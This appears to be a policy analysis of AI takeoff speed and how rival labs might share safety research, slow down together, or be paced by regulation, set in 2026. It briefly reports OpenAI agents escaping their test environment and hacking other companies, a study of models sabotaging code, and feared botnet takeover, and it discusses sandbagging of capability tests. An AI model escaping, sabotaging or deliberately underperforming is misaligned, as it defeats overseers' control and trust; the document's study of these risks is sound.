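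A faster takeoff makes the first two problems worse. A three-month delay in publishing could last for most of a fast takeoff, and one secret discovery near the end might decide who wins. A single lab also can't get the benefits by publishing alone, because its rivals could use its discoveries and keep theirs secret. Gan's result supports a rule that binds every lab, but it doesn't give a lab a reason to share its capability research on its own.

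### Would labs use better safety research to go faster?

Sharing safety methods makes each lab's safety research more productive, because its staff don't have to discover everything themselves. Three labs that pooled their results could each learn up to three times as fast, though the gain would be smaller if their work overlapped.

Gan tested how racing labs would respond to more productive safety research:

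| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs stay at a 50% research share | Research share they choose | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of the usual level | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Usual level | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice | 32% | 95% | 44% |

When AI is safer, a delay removes less danger, but being first is worth as much as before. So when safety research becomes more productive than usual, labs speed up and lose 26–34% of the safety gain. For example, if productivity rises by a quarter, risk falls by nine percentage points, rather than the 12 it would have fallen if labs had kept to their old speed.

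That still leaves most of the benefit, so it is a poor argument against sharing. The top row also shows that labs don't always respond by speeding up. When safety research is unproductive, labs learn too little from a month's delay to justify waiting, so they race as fast as they can. They slow down when productivity rises from that level to the usual one.

In Gan's nine- and twelve-month takeoffs, labs already put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the maximum. They couldn't raise that share in response to better safety methods, so they would keep more of the gain in safety. The difficulty in a fast takeoff is getting rivals to adopt the methods in time.

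### Should governments make labs publish safety research?

The AI Futures Project proposes that the American government require each leading lab to either use a minimum share of its computing power for published safety research or donate that share to outside safety groups. The requirement would start at about 5%, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if labs misused all of it for capability work. If the requirement seemed to produce real safety progress, the government could raise it to about 25%.

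A publication requirement is meant to spare regulators from judging what counts as safety research. That is hard to judge because a lab knows far more about its own experiments than a regulator does, and many experiments advance both safety and capabilities. A lab that must publish its results has little reason to disguise capability research as safety work, since it would pay for all the computing power and then share any discovery with its competitors. Gan's open-source result depends on the same incentive.

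By default, labs would publish their results and code. They could keep some code secret by prior agreement, for instance if it would reveal how a model is built. Researchers could ask outside auditors to approve other exceptions. The auditors would see everything and make sure labs published any capability progress.

Too much openness could make safety research less useful. If a lab had to publish the models and code it used in experiments, it might refuse to use its best models and production code, and would then study systems that differ from the ones it runs. This matters most in a fast takeoff, when the newest internal models may quickly become very different from anything the public has seen. The AI Futures Project suggests instead that auditors check whether the work is really about safety and estimate how much it helps capabilities.

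The group pairs the safety requirement with a rule that labs use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Gan's model suggests that this limit on capability research is essential. When Gan raised every lab's safety share to 25% without the limit, the labs put all the rest into capability research, and the risk fell only from 75% to 54%. With capability research held to 5%, the same equations give a risk of about 12%. If published safety work also helped capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the risk would be about 19%.

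### What do labs share today?

In the summer of 2025, rival labs OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant to some jailbreaks than OpenAI's reasoning models. In tests designed to catch invented facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and made more things up.

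Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse.

The exercise had two limitations that would matter much more in a takeoff. It covered only models that the companies had already released, but the most dangerous models in a takeoff may never be released. The companies also published their results on 27 August, after OpenAI had launched GPT-5. A delay of a few weeks between testing and publication did little harm in 2025, but in a fast takeoff the tested models might no longer matter by the time the results came out.

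Tests designed for one company's models can also miss faults in another's. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude the same prompts that people had used successfully against particular OpenAI models. Claude did well, but people attacking Claude directly might have found different weaknesses.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers more companies but is less open. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities such as helping with weapons or acting autonomously. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security.

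This arrangement protects against some of the risks of sharing, because rivals can't legally use the information to improve their products and attackers don't see it. But neither Elon Musk's AI company nor any Chinese lab belongs to the Forum. The Forum plans to invite other leading developers to take part.

Companies may still hold back if they fear that rivals, regulators or courts will use the information against them. The Forum therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports. If telling other labs about a near miss automatically triggered a report to the government, companies would share fewer near misses. This concern is reasonable, but it also serves the interests of companies that would rather not report their mistakes.

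Sharing between labs seems to have increased since then. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver, though a bill in Congress would give AI companies a narrow one for sharing information about certain risks.

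Labs publish much less about capabilities than they used to. IFP notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how performance improves with more computing power and data. Today, companies disclose little about how they train their best models, how they divide their computing power, or how far ahead their internal models are of their public ones.

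Some of this secrecy makes it harder to see takeoff coming. IFP wants labs to publish how much of their research they have handed over to AI and how quickly their models are improving as a result. It argues that most leading labs in America and China already understand the general technical facts, so publishing those would hardly change who is ahead. This argument is less convincing for a lab's own speed-up, because rivals who learned of it could decide they need to hurry. IFP accepts that some breakthroughs should stay secret.

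The law requires labs to share little of this information. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken out of their test environment and hacked other companies. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, so other labs could check their own test environments for similar flaws. A lab with more to lose from disclosure might have kept the incident secret.

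### Have rivals adopted shared methods?

The public evidence that labs adopt each other's safety methods is thin. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer. It doesn't name the methods or say how long members took to use them. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't check these claims.

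OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found in the 2025 cross-evaluation generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. It reported that GPT-5 was better in several of these areas, but credited part of the improvement to one of its own training techniques. OpenAI did find some of the unfamiliar test scenarios useful, such as those testing whether a model would act as a whistleblower.

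Anthropic has published many methods and free tools, including Bloom, which generates tests of a model's behaviour, and AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours for researchers to find. It has also tested its rivals' models, most recently in a July 2026 study of models that sabotaged code and helped with fraud. These tests show that a lab can examine its rivals' public models without their help, but not that the rivals changed anything as a result.

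Amodei's account of recruitment is the most direct claim that labs copy each other's safety practices. But Amodei has an interest in believing it, because it helps justify Anthropic's existence. A rival that becomes "much more interested" in a practice may also adopt only the parts that recruits can see. Internal monitoring and security are harder for recruits to judge, and they would matter most in a takeoff.

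Labs could easily collect better evidence. Each of the Forum's members could record when it receives a method, first tests it and starts using it on its most capable internal models. If the time from receipt to use is usually a few weeks, sharing could still help in a takeoff of less than a year. If it is six months or more, a lab that expects a fast takeoff should spend less effort on publishing new methods and more on getting its rivals to install the best existing ones now.

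## Can labs slow down together, and does fast takeoff make that harder?

Rival labs can slow down together without a government forcing them to, but only if the danger is high enough and each lab can see what the others are doing. A fast takeoff usually makes this harder, because a lab that cheats can get further ahead before anyone notices. In autumn 2026, the leaders of several American labs said they supported slowing down. By early December their companies had agreed to audits, but not to any common limit on speed.

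### When is a joint slowdown stable?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when two firms that care only about profit would choose to slow down. Each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race) and change it at any time. Safety, which includes both alignment research and society's preparations, improves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable firm's AI is no further along than safety. If it gets ahead, both firms face the same risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

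Each unit of capability that a firm's AI gains raises the firm's profit by a proportion α, and each unit that its rival's AI gains lowers that profit by a smaller proportion β. If both firms advance at the same speed, their profits grow at α − β times that speed. They can race together at speed 1, or pace together at speed g and never get ahead of safety.

Suppose the hazard is the same whenever AI is ahead of safety, however far ahead it is. For two level firms, each dollar of current annual profit is then worth:

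- if both pace: 1 ÷ (discount rate − g(α − β))
- if both race: 1 ÷ (discount rate + hazard − (α − β))

The discount rate is how much less a firm values profit for each year it has to wait. Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together if:

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the annual risk of losing everything, and the right side is the extra profit growth from racing.

A firm also has to consider what its rival will do. Fudenberg and Koh find a second, higher cutoff at (1 − g)α, above which racing is no longer stable, in the sense of a Nash equilibrium. With α at 0.10, β at 0.05 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are:

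| Hazard while AI is ahead of safety | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% a year | Only racing |
| 2.5% to 5% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Only pacing |

In the middle range, both firms would earn more if both adopted pacing, but neither can make that happen alone. In one of the paper's examples, the rival never slows down, so a leader that slows until the rival catches up and then races again earns 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, so public promises to slow down could help if rivals believe them. Above the middle range, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, because a short period without danger is worth more than the part of its lead it gives up.

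In the version of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leading firm loses its lead. The firm that is behind races until it catches up, after which the two advance together. Having everyone slow down while one lab stays ahead is a different arrangement, and this model doesn't show that it would be stable.

The firms also have to start slowing down in time. If AI is already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up takes too long to be worthwhile, and both firms race. With a 4% hazard and a discount rate of 10% a year, two evenly matched firms in the example above would wait up to about 3.2 years.

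Pacing is easier to sustain when the hazard is higher, the firms are more patient or safety improves faster. Faster safety progress helps because Fudenberg and Koh's firms pace at the speed of safety, so they can go faster without danger and give up less by pacing. This need not conflict with Gan's finding that labs speed up when safety research becomes more productive than usual.

The model is pessimistic in one way, because its firms ignore any harm a disaster does to other people. If they cared about that harm, they would pace at lower hazards. But the model has only two firms, and the real industry has more.

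### What does a faster takeoff change?

Fudenberg and Koh fix the top speed at 1. A simple extension of their model lets it be any number s, so that a larger s means a faster takeoff. Pacing together is then worth at least as much as racing together if:

hazard ≥ (s − g)(α − β)

With α − β at 0.05 and g at 0.5, tripling the top speed from 1 to 3 raises the hazard required for pacing to beat racing from 2.5% to 12.5% a year. Two firms facing a 10% hazard would therefore be better off if both paced in the slower takeoff, but better off if both raced in the faster one. This extension isn't in the paper, and it compares only the firms' earnings when both race and when both pace, so it doesn't show that either outcome would be stable. At the higher speed, the paper's assumptions would require a discount rate above 15% a year, which is high for a large company.

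The required hazard rises fivefold because AI's lead over safety now grows five times as fast. If AI also made safety research three times as fast, the required hazard would rise only threefold, to 7.5%. And if the hazard itself tripled too, the faster takeoff wouldn't change the comparison.

The assumption of a constant hazard matters a great deal here. It makes an AI that is slightly ahead of safety as dangerous as one that is far ahead, so racing faster raises profit without raising the danger per year. If the hazard instead grows in proportion to the gap, a faster race reaches the most dangerous stage sooner, which partly offsets its appeal. With a discount rate of 20%, tripling the top speed then raises the hazard required for a joint slowdown at any given gap by only about 30%. A fast takeoff is therefore much less of an obstacle to slowing down together if labs believe the danger keeps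 rising as the gap between capability and safety widens.

### Why do hidden models weaken restraint?

Labs use their newest models internally before they release them, so a lab could break an agreement to slow down for months before its rivals knew. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it where the rival can see it. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of L × (1 − g). Its rival then starts racing too, but can't close the gap.

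Firms can tolerate a longer lag when the hazard is higher, so secrecy does the most damage when labs are only just willing to slow down. With the same numbers as before and a discount rate of 10%, the longest tolerable lag is about six and a half months if the hazard is 2.6% a year, just above the lower cutoff, and 2.9 years if it is 3%. Above 5%, pacing is possible however long the lag.

A higher top speed makes the hidden lead bigger. With g at 0.5, six months of secret racing gives a lead of 0.25 units of capability at a top speed of 1 and 1.25 units at a top speed of 3.

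Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly an employee's access, could shorten the lag. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to having such evaluators and gave METR as an example. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, examine how it trains its models and test the finished ones.

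An evaluator helps rival labs trust each other only if they learn what it finds. METR's report on Anthropic took eleven weeks of work at the company, and Anthropic redacted parts of it. Eleven weeks would be quick enough in a takeoff of several years, but in a three-month takeoff the race would be nearly over by then. Labs that expect a fast takeoff could let evaluators warn the other labs immediately when one lab exceeds an agreed speed, without revealing how.

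Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf objects that bank supervisors work only because serious government penalties back them up. This is a good reason to give evaluators legal support. But evaluators might still do some good without it, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the rival punishes a breach by racing as soon as it discovers one. That race puts both firms at risk.

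### What did the labs do in 2026?

In June, Anthropic said it would spend the coming months bringing together governments, researchers and rival companies to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train" about AI that improves itself.

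In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down, which is easier to support than an immediate slowdown.

Amodei went further in September, arguing that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The recent speed-up in AI research and the escape of OpenAI's agents had changed Amodei's mind. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

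Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because labs wouldn't have known what to do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. Studying them to learn how to align dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

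This is a reasonable argument for doing alignment research late, but a weaker one against slowing down early. Labs could have used extra time in 2023 to improve their security, and governments could have used it to work out how to verify an agreement. Waiting until the models are informative is also riskier in a fast takeoff, because the time between informative models and dangerous ones may be very short.

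The plan has three steps. First, each lab admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for the others. Labs in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all responded favourably.

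On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

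Gan points out that the Accord has no penalties and leaves each lab free to choose its speed. In Gan's model, the Accord doesn't slow the race, because a lab gains as much as before from arriving early. The Accord's audits could still reduce the risk if they led labs to do more safety work. They could also give labs some practice at being inspected, and any limit on speed would require inspections.

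Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, proposing that Congress require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic also slowed some of its own work. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, unlike OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

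*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect of a six-week delay depends on takeoff speed. If three labs are level and the delay sets one of them back by the full six weeks, that lab's chance of winning falls from 33% to 31% under Gan's value for a head start. If its odds were instead proportional to its relative capability, and capability doubled every half month, its chance would fall to 7%, a loss few labs would accept voluntarily.

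### Which limits would work in a fast takeoff?

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the American government to pace the leading labs:

- Pause all improvement of the most capable models, including internal ones.
- Make labs use most of their computing power to serve customers and a further share for published safety research, leaving little for capability research.
- Let labs use AI for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
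- Set a maximum level of risk, with outside assessors judging how much risk each lab creates.

The group sees the pause as a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation. Labs could comply by using all their computing power to serve customers. This would stop a takeoff of any speed, and it would help in a fast one because officials wouldn't need months to design it. But nobody could improve the models while the pause lasted, so the pressure to end it would be strong.

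The limits on computing power and on newer models both allow progress to continue. Gan's equations give a rough idea of how they would work at different speeds. Here is how long takeoff would last, in months:

| Takeoff at full speed | Capability research limited to 5% of computing power | AI research limited to nine-month-old models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 20 | 16 |
| 18 | 33 | 25 |
| 36 | 54 | 43 |

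The nine-month rule more than doubles a three-month takeoff but lengthens a three-year one by only a fifth. A nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one when AI improves slowly, but far worse when AI improves quickly, so in a fast takeoff the lab loses most of the model's help. The AI Futures Project therefore hopes that people who doubt a fast takeoff will accept the rule, because they should expect it to slow AI progress very little. The table probably understates the effect, since its estimates rest on the assumption that the older models labs would use at the start are already automated coders.

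The limit on computing power adds more months than the nine-month rule at every speed in the table, but most of them come early, while AI is still relatively weak. In the 18-month example, the second half of the capability gain takes three months at full speed, four under the computing limit and six under the nine-month rule. If the greatest danger comes near the end, as Gan and the AI Futures Project assume, the nine-month rule adds more time when it is most useful.

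The rule also delays when an AI that can sabotage research, or pass its own aims to the next model, gets the chance to do so. Under it, the public may be using a model before the lab uses it for research, which gives outsiders time to find its faults. But it is hard to decide what counts as AI research. Auditors would have to judge this from what a model was doing, and exceptions for safety research would give labs an obvious way to cheat.

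Anthropic has started a much weaker version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future AI more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait to pressure to keep pace with other labs. In Gan's 18-month example, a 14-day rule would add less than a month to takeoff, and a 90-day rule would add about three and a half months.

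The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver ought to stop. The figures above support the complaint that 14 days will do little. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and it could still be useful practice, because a lab that has never kept its best model out of its own research will find it hard to start in the middle of takeoff.

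The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would be best if assessors could apply it well. A lab could meet the limit by slowing down, using safer designs, monitoring its AI more closely or withdrawing a model that misbehaves. In the group's example, each of three companies is allowed to create about a 1% chance of an irreversible AI takeover per month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

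A monthly limit allows less total risk in a short takeoff. If three companies each used the full 1% each month, the chance of a takeover would be 24% over nine months, 42% over 18 months and 60% over 30 months. A regulator would therefore have to lower the limit if takeoff turned out to be slow. In a fast takeoff, the limit would slow labs down automatically, because they would otherwise exceed it.

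Assessors would find a fast takeoff hardest to judge, because they would have to estimate the danger of a lab's next systems from experience with systems that may be far less capable. Companies would press them for favourable answers, and a government could use their opinions to punish a company it disliked. A rule based on computing power or a model's age is cruder, but breaches of it are easier to prove.

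OpenAI has proposed limiting capability instead of speed. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This rule would suit a fast takeoff because labs would have to stop at the same capability level whether they reached it in a month or a year, but it only works if everyone can agree on how to measure that level.

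OpenAI suggested using perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

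Kaplan's objections apply to this measure, so a broader one might work better. The AI Futures Project suggests an index that combines many benchmarks, some of them private so that labs can't prepare for them. A lab might still train its AI to score badly on purpose. The group thinks auditors could catch this by training the model further on research tasks and seeing whether hidden abilities appear. It thinks they could also have AI check the lab's records for signs that the lab trained the model to score badly.

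The group would start pacing AI development aggressively around when the automated coder arrives, though its members disagree about whether to start now. They all want the government to impose moderate limits immediately, so that officials and auditors get practice. That advice makes most sense if takeoff is fast, because nobody would have time to test new rules once takeoff begins.

### Would a joint slowdown break antitrust law?

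Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less, and an agreement between labs to improve their products more slowly could look like that kind of deal. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

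Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and proposes another way to organise safety talks. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one, but they welcomed guidance from regulators.

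Labs could avoid much of the problem if a government limited how fast they could develop AI, because they would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. The rule would also bind labs that wouldn't have joined an agreement. The AI Futures Project mainly has federal rules in mind, though it thinks state rules or coordination between companies might be enough for some of its proposals.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that labs could also slow down without signing an agreement, if each watches its rival and adjusts its own speed. American courts generally don't treat this kind of parallel behaviour as illegal by itself. But it works only if labs can see each other's internal progress, and arranging to share that information may look like coordination. Clear guidance on what evaluators may tell rival labs would therefore be useful even without a waiver.

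A fast takeoff makes the legal problem more urgent. A court case or an act of Congress can easily take longer than the 18 months that takeoff lasts in the AI Futures Project's example. If labs wait until takeoff starts to ask what they may legally discuss, they are unlikely to get an answer in time.

### Are the leading labs protecting themselves?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be reconciled, and notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale, which took place in November.

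A slowdown could help the leading company. If every lab slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead, and new competitors may struggle to pay for audits. The choice of 14 days over the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends also supports Karpf's view that a company won't restrain itself enough while it has rivals and must satisfy investors.

A slowdown can still be a good idea if labs want it out of self-interest. Every lab in Gan's model earns more under a common rule than in a race, so labs would have a selfish reason to ask for the rule, but it would make everyone else safer too. The problem would be a rule that gives the leader an advantage that safety doesn't require.

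Some of Amodei's positions are hard to explain as self-protection. A company that wanted to use regulation to protect itself would probably want federal law to replace stricter state laws and to block lawsuits against companies that followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei arguing instead that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can go beyond, and that companies that obey it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

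Mowshowitz strongly agrees with those positions but doubts Anthropic's "Race to the Top", because it encourages rivals to copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices. If those practices are far from good enough, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading them doesn't justify speeding up rivals. A lab in second place can also set an example for others.

A fairer test of a leader's motives would be whether it accepts a slowdown that leaves it worse off. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader lets its rival catch up. Anthropic's six-week delay goes a small way toward meeting that test, because OpenAI and Google could have used the time to narrow its lead.

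### Would China win?

If American labs slow down and Chinese labs don't, China could take the lead. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that they have a substantial advantage in computing power. That advantage gives the United States some room to slow down, which the AI Futures Project estimates at about a year.

The group gives other reasons to slow down even if China refuses at first. American labs can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so a race could end with China stealing superhuman AI soon after an American lab builds it. A lab that slowed its capability work and hurried to improve its security might end up with a larger lead when it mattered. China might also slow down for its own safety. If it didn't, and looked likely to overtake American labs, they could speed up again.

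Judging when to speed up again is harder in a fast takeoff. A year's delay would more than double the length of a nine-month takeoff, so the United States could gain a great deal by using its lead to slow down. But if Chinese capability were doubling every half month, misjudging China's progress by two months would mean being off by four doublings, so American officials would need very good intelligence to know when to stop waiting. In a takeoff of several years they could correct an error, although a year's delay would lengthen the takeoff by a smaller proportion.

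An agreement with China could provide years or even decades of extra time, according to the AI Futures Project. Amodei wants the United States to pursue such an agreement while keeping its restrictions on chip exports, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might help in an emergency, but it can't show whether a lab in the other country is secretly training a stronger model.

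Checking that would take more than evaluators with company laptops, because a government can interfere with equipment and hide whole data centres. Inspectors might need devices attached to the network cables in each data centre to show how its chips are being used. They would also have to find any chips that a country had failed to declare. A long agreement would also create a stockpile of unused chips, which could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project's plan in *AI 2040* therefore includes a way for each side to destroy the other's computing power if that happens.

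None of this equipment could be designed, built and installed during a takeoff of a few months. The tools requested in the July letter would have to exist before takeoff began. The AI Futures Project expects that without them, an emergency agreement might require both countries to shut down most of their AI chips for a time, which would be far more expensive than slowing down.

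## What should a lab do if it does not know how fast takeoff will be?

A lab has to choose a strategy before it knows how fast takeoff will be. It can still choose sensibly by estimating how likely each speed is and how much each option would help or hurt at that speed. It can also put off part of the decision by planning now what it will do if certain warning signs appear. This works only if the signs appear early enough and the lab follows the plan.

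### A pause that helps at one speed and hurts at another

Suppose a lab has one careless rival, and whichever of them finishes takeoff first determines what happens to everyone. The numbers in this example are invented. The lab has a 60% chance of finishing first. Its AI has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, and its rival's has a 40% risk. A pause would cut the lab's own risk to 10%. In a gradual takeoff, the lab could catch up after the pause, so its chance of finishing first would stay at 60%. In a fast takeoff, the rival would probably overtake it, and the lab's chance would fall to 30%.

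The total risk of catastrophe is then:

| | Gradual takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| The lab carries on | 28% | 28% |
| The lab pauses | 22% | 31% |

The pause cuts the risk by 6 percentage points if takeoff is gradual and adds 3 if it is fast. If p is the chance of a fast takeoff, the average cut in risk is:

6 × (1 − p) − 3 × p = 6 − 9p

A pause would do twice as much good in a gradual takeoff as harm in a fast one, so pausing is better as long as the chance of a fast takeoff is below two thirds. A lab that thinks a fast takeoff is slightly more likely than a gradual one should still pause.

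A fast takeoff would probably make both labs' AIs more dangerous, which the table doesn't include. But if it raised both risks by the same number of points, the comparison between pausing and carrying on wouldn't change.

The lab's lead and its rival's carelessness matter much more. With a longer lead, the lab might still have a 50% chance of finishing first after pausing in a fast takeoff. The pause would then cut the risk by 3 points instead of adding 3. If the rival's AI carried a 25% risk instead of 40%, the pause would cut the total risk by 1.5 points in a fast takeoff, even if the rival were just as likely to overtake the lab. In both cases the pause reduces risk at either speed, so the lab can decide without a forecast. Finding out how careful its rival is may be more useful than further debate about takeoff speed.

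### How much is a warning sign worth?

If fast and gradual takeoff are equally likely, pausing cuts the risk by 1.5 points on average. With a perfect warning sign, the lab would learn the speed in time to decide, and would pause only if takeoff was gradual. That would cut the risk by 6 points half the time, or 3 points on average, which is 1.5 points more than pausing without the sign.

The value of a sign depends on how unsure the lab is to begin with. A perfect sign is worth the most, 2 points, when the chance of a fast takeoff is two thirds, because pausing and carrying on then look equally good to the lab. If the chance is 10%, the sign is worth only 0.3 points, because the lab should pause even without it and would rarely be wrong.

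Real signs are less reliable. If fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, a sign that is right 80% of the time at either speed is worth 0.6 points. A sign that is right two thirds of the time is worth nothing, because even after a warning of fast takeoff the lab would do no better by carrying on than by pausing.

Waiting for a sign of how fast takeoff will be also has a drawback, because a later pause may achieve less. In a gradual takeoff, a pause today would cut the risk by 6 points. If fast and gradual takeoff are equally likely, waiting for a perfectly reliable sign is better than pausing now only if the later pause would still cut the risk in a gradual takeoff by more than 3 points.

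### Three rules for choosing

The simplest rule, acting on the most likely speed, goes wrong when the stakes differ between speeds. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 60%, a lab following this rule does not pause, although pausing would cut the average risk by 0.6 points. Under the same rule, a lab that accepted Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 would not prepare for one.

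Another rule is to plan for the speed at which the lab's own effort matters most. Suppose a safety team could either prepare emergency controls that would cut the risk by 5 percentage points in a fast takeoff, or do other work that would cut it by only 1 point in a gradual one, because governments and other labs would have years to help. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 20%, the emergency controls would cut the risk by 1 point on average and the other work by 0.8, so the team should prepare for a fast takeoff even though it is less likely.

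This rule is useful only if the lab takes the probabilities into account. The pause in the table matters most in a gradual takeoff, so a lab that ignored the probabilities would pause even if it was 90% sure of a fast takeoff, when pausing would add 2.1 points of risk on average. A lab can also easily make too many convenient assumptions. It might plan for a world where takeoff is gradual, alignment is fairly easy and rivals cooperate, because it can do the most good there. If each of these has an independent 50% chance, the chance that all three hold is one in eight.

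A lab could instead choose an act that does tolerably well at every takeoff speed, but the choice depends on what "tolerably" means. If the lab wants the lowest worst-case risk, it should carry on, because that risk is 28% if it carries on and 31% if it pauses. If it wants to avoid the biggest mistake, it should pause, because wrongly pausing adds 3 percentage points of risk and wrongly carrying on adds 6. Neither rule depends on how likely a fast takeoff is.

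Searching for tolerable acts is more useful when it leads the lab to new options. A shorter pause might cut the lab's own risk to 15% and leave it with a 50% chance of finishing first in a fast takeoff. That would reduce the total risk in both cases, by 3 percentage points in a gradual takeoff and by half a point in a fast one. On average, it would reduce risk more than the longer pause whenever the chance of a fast takeoff is above about 46%.

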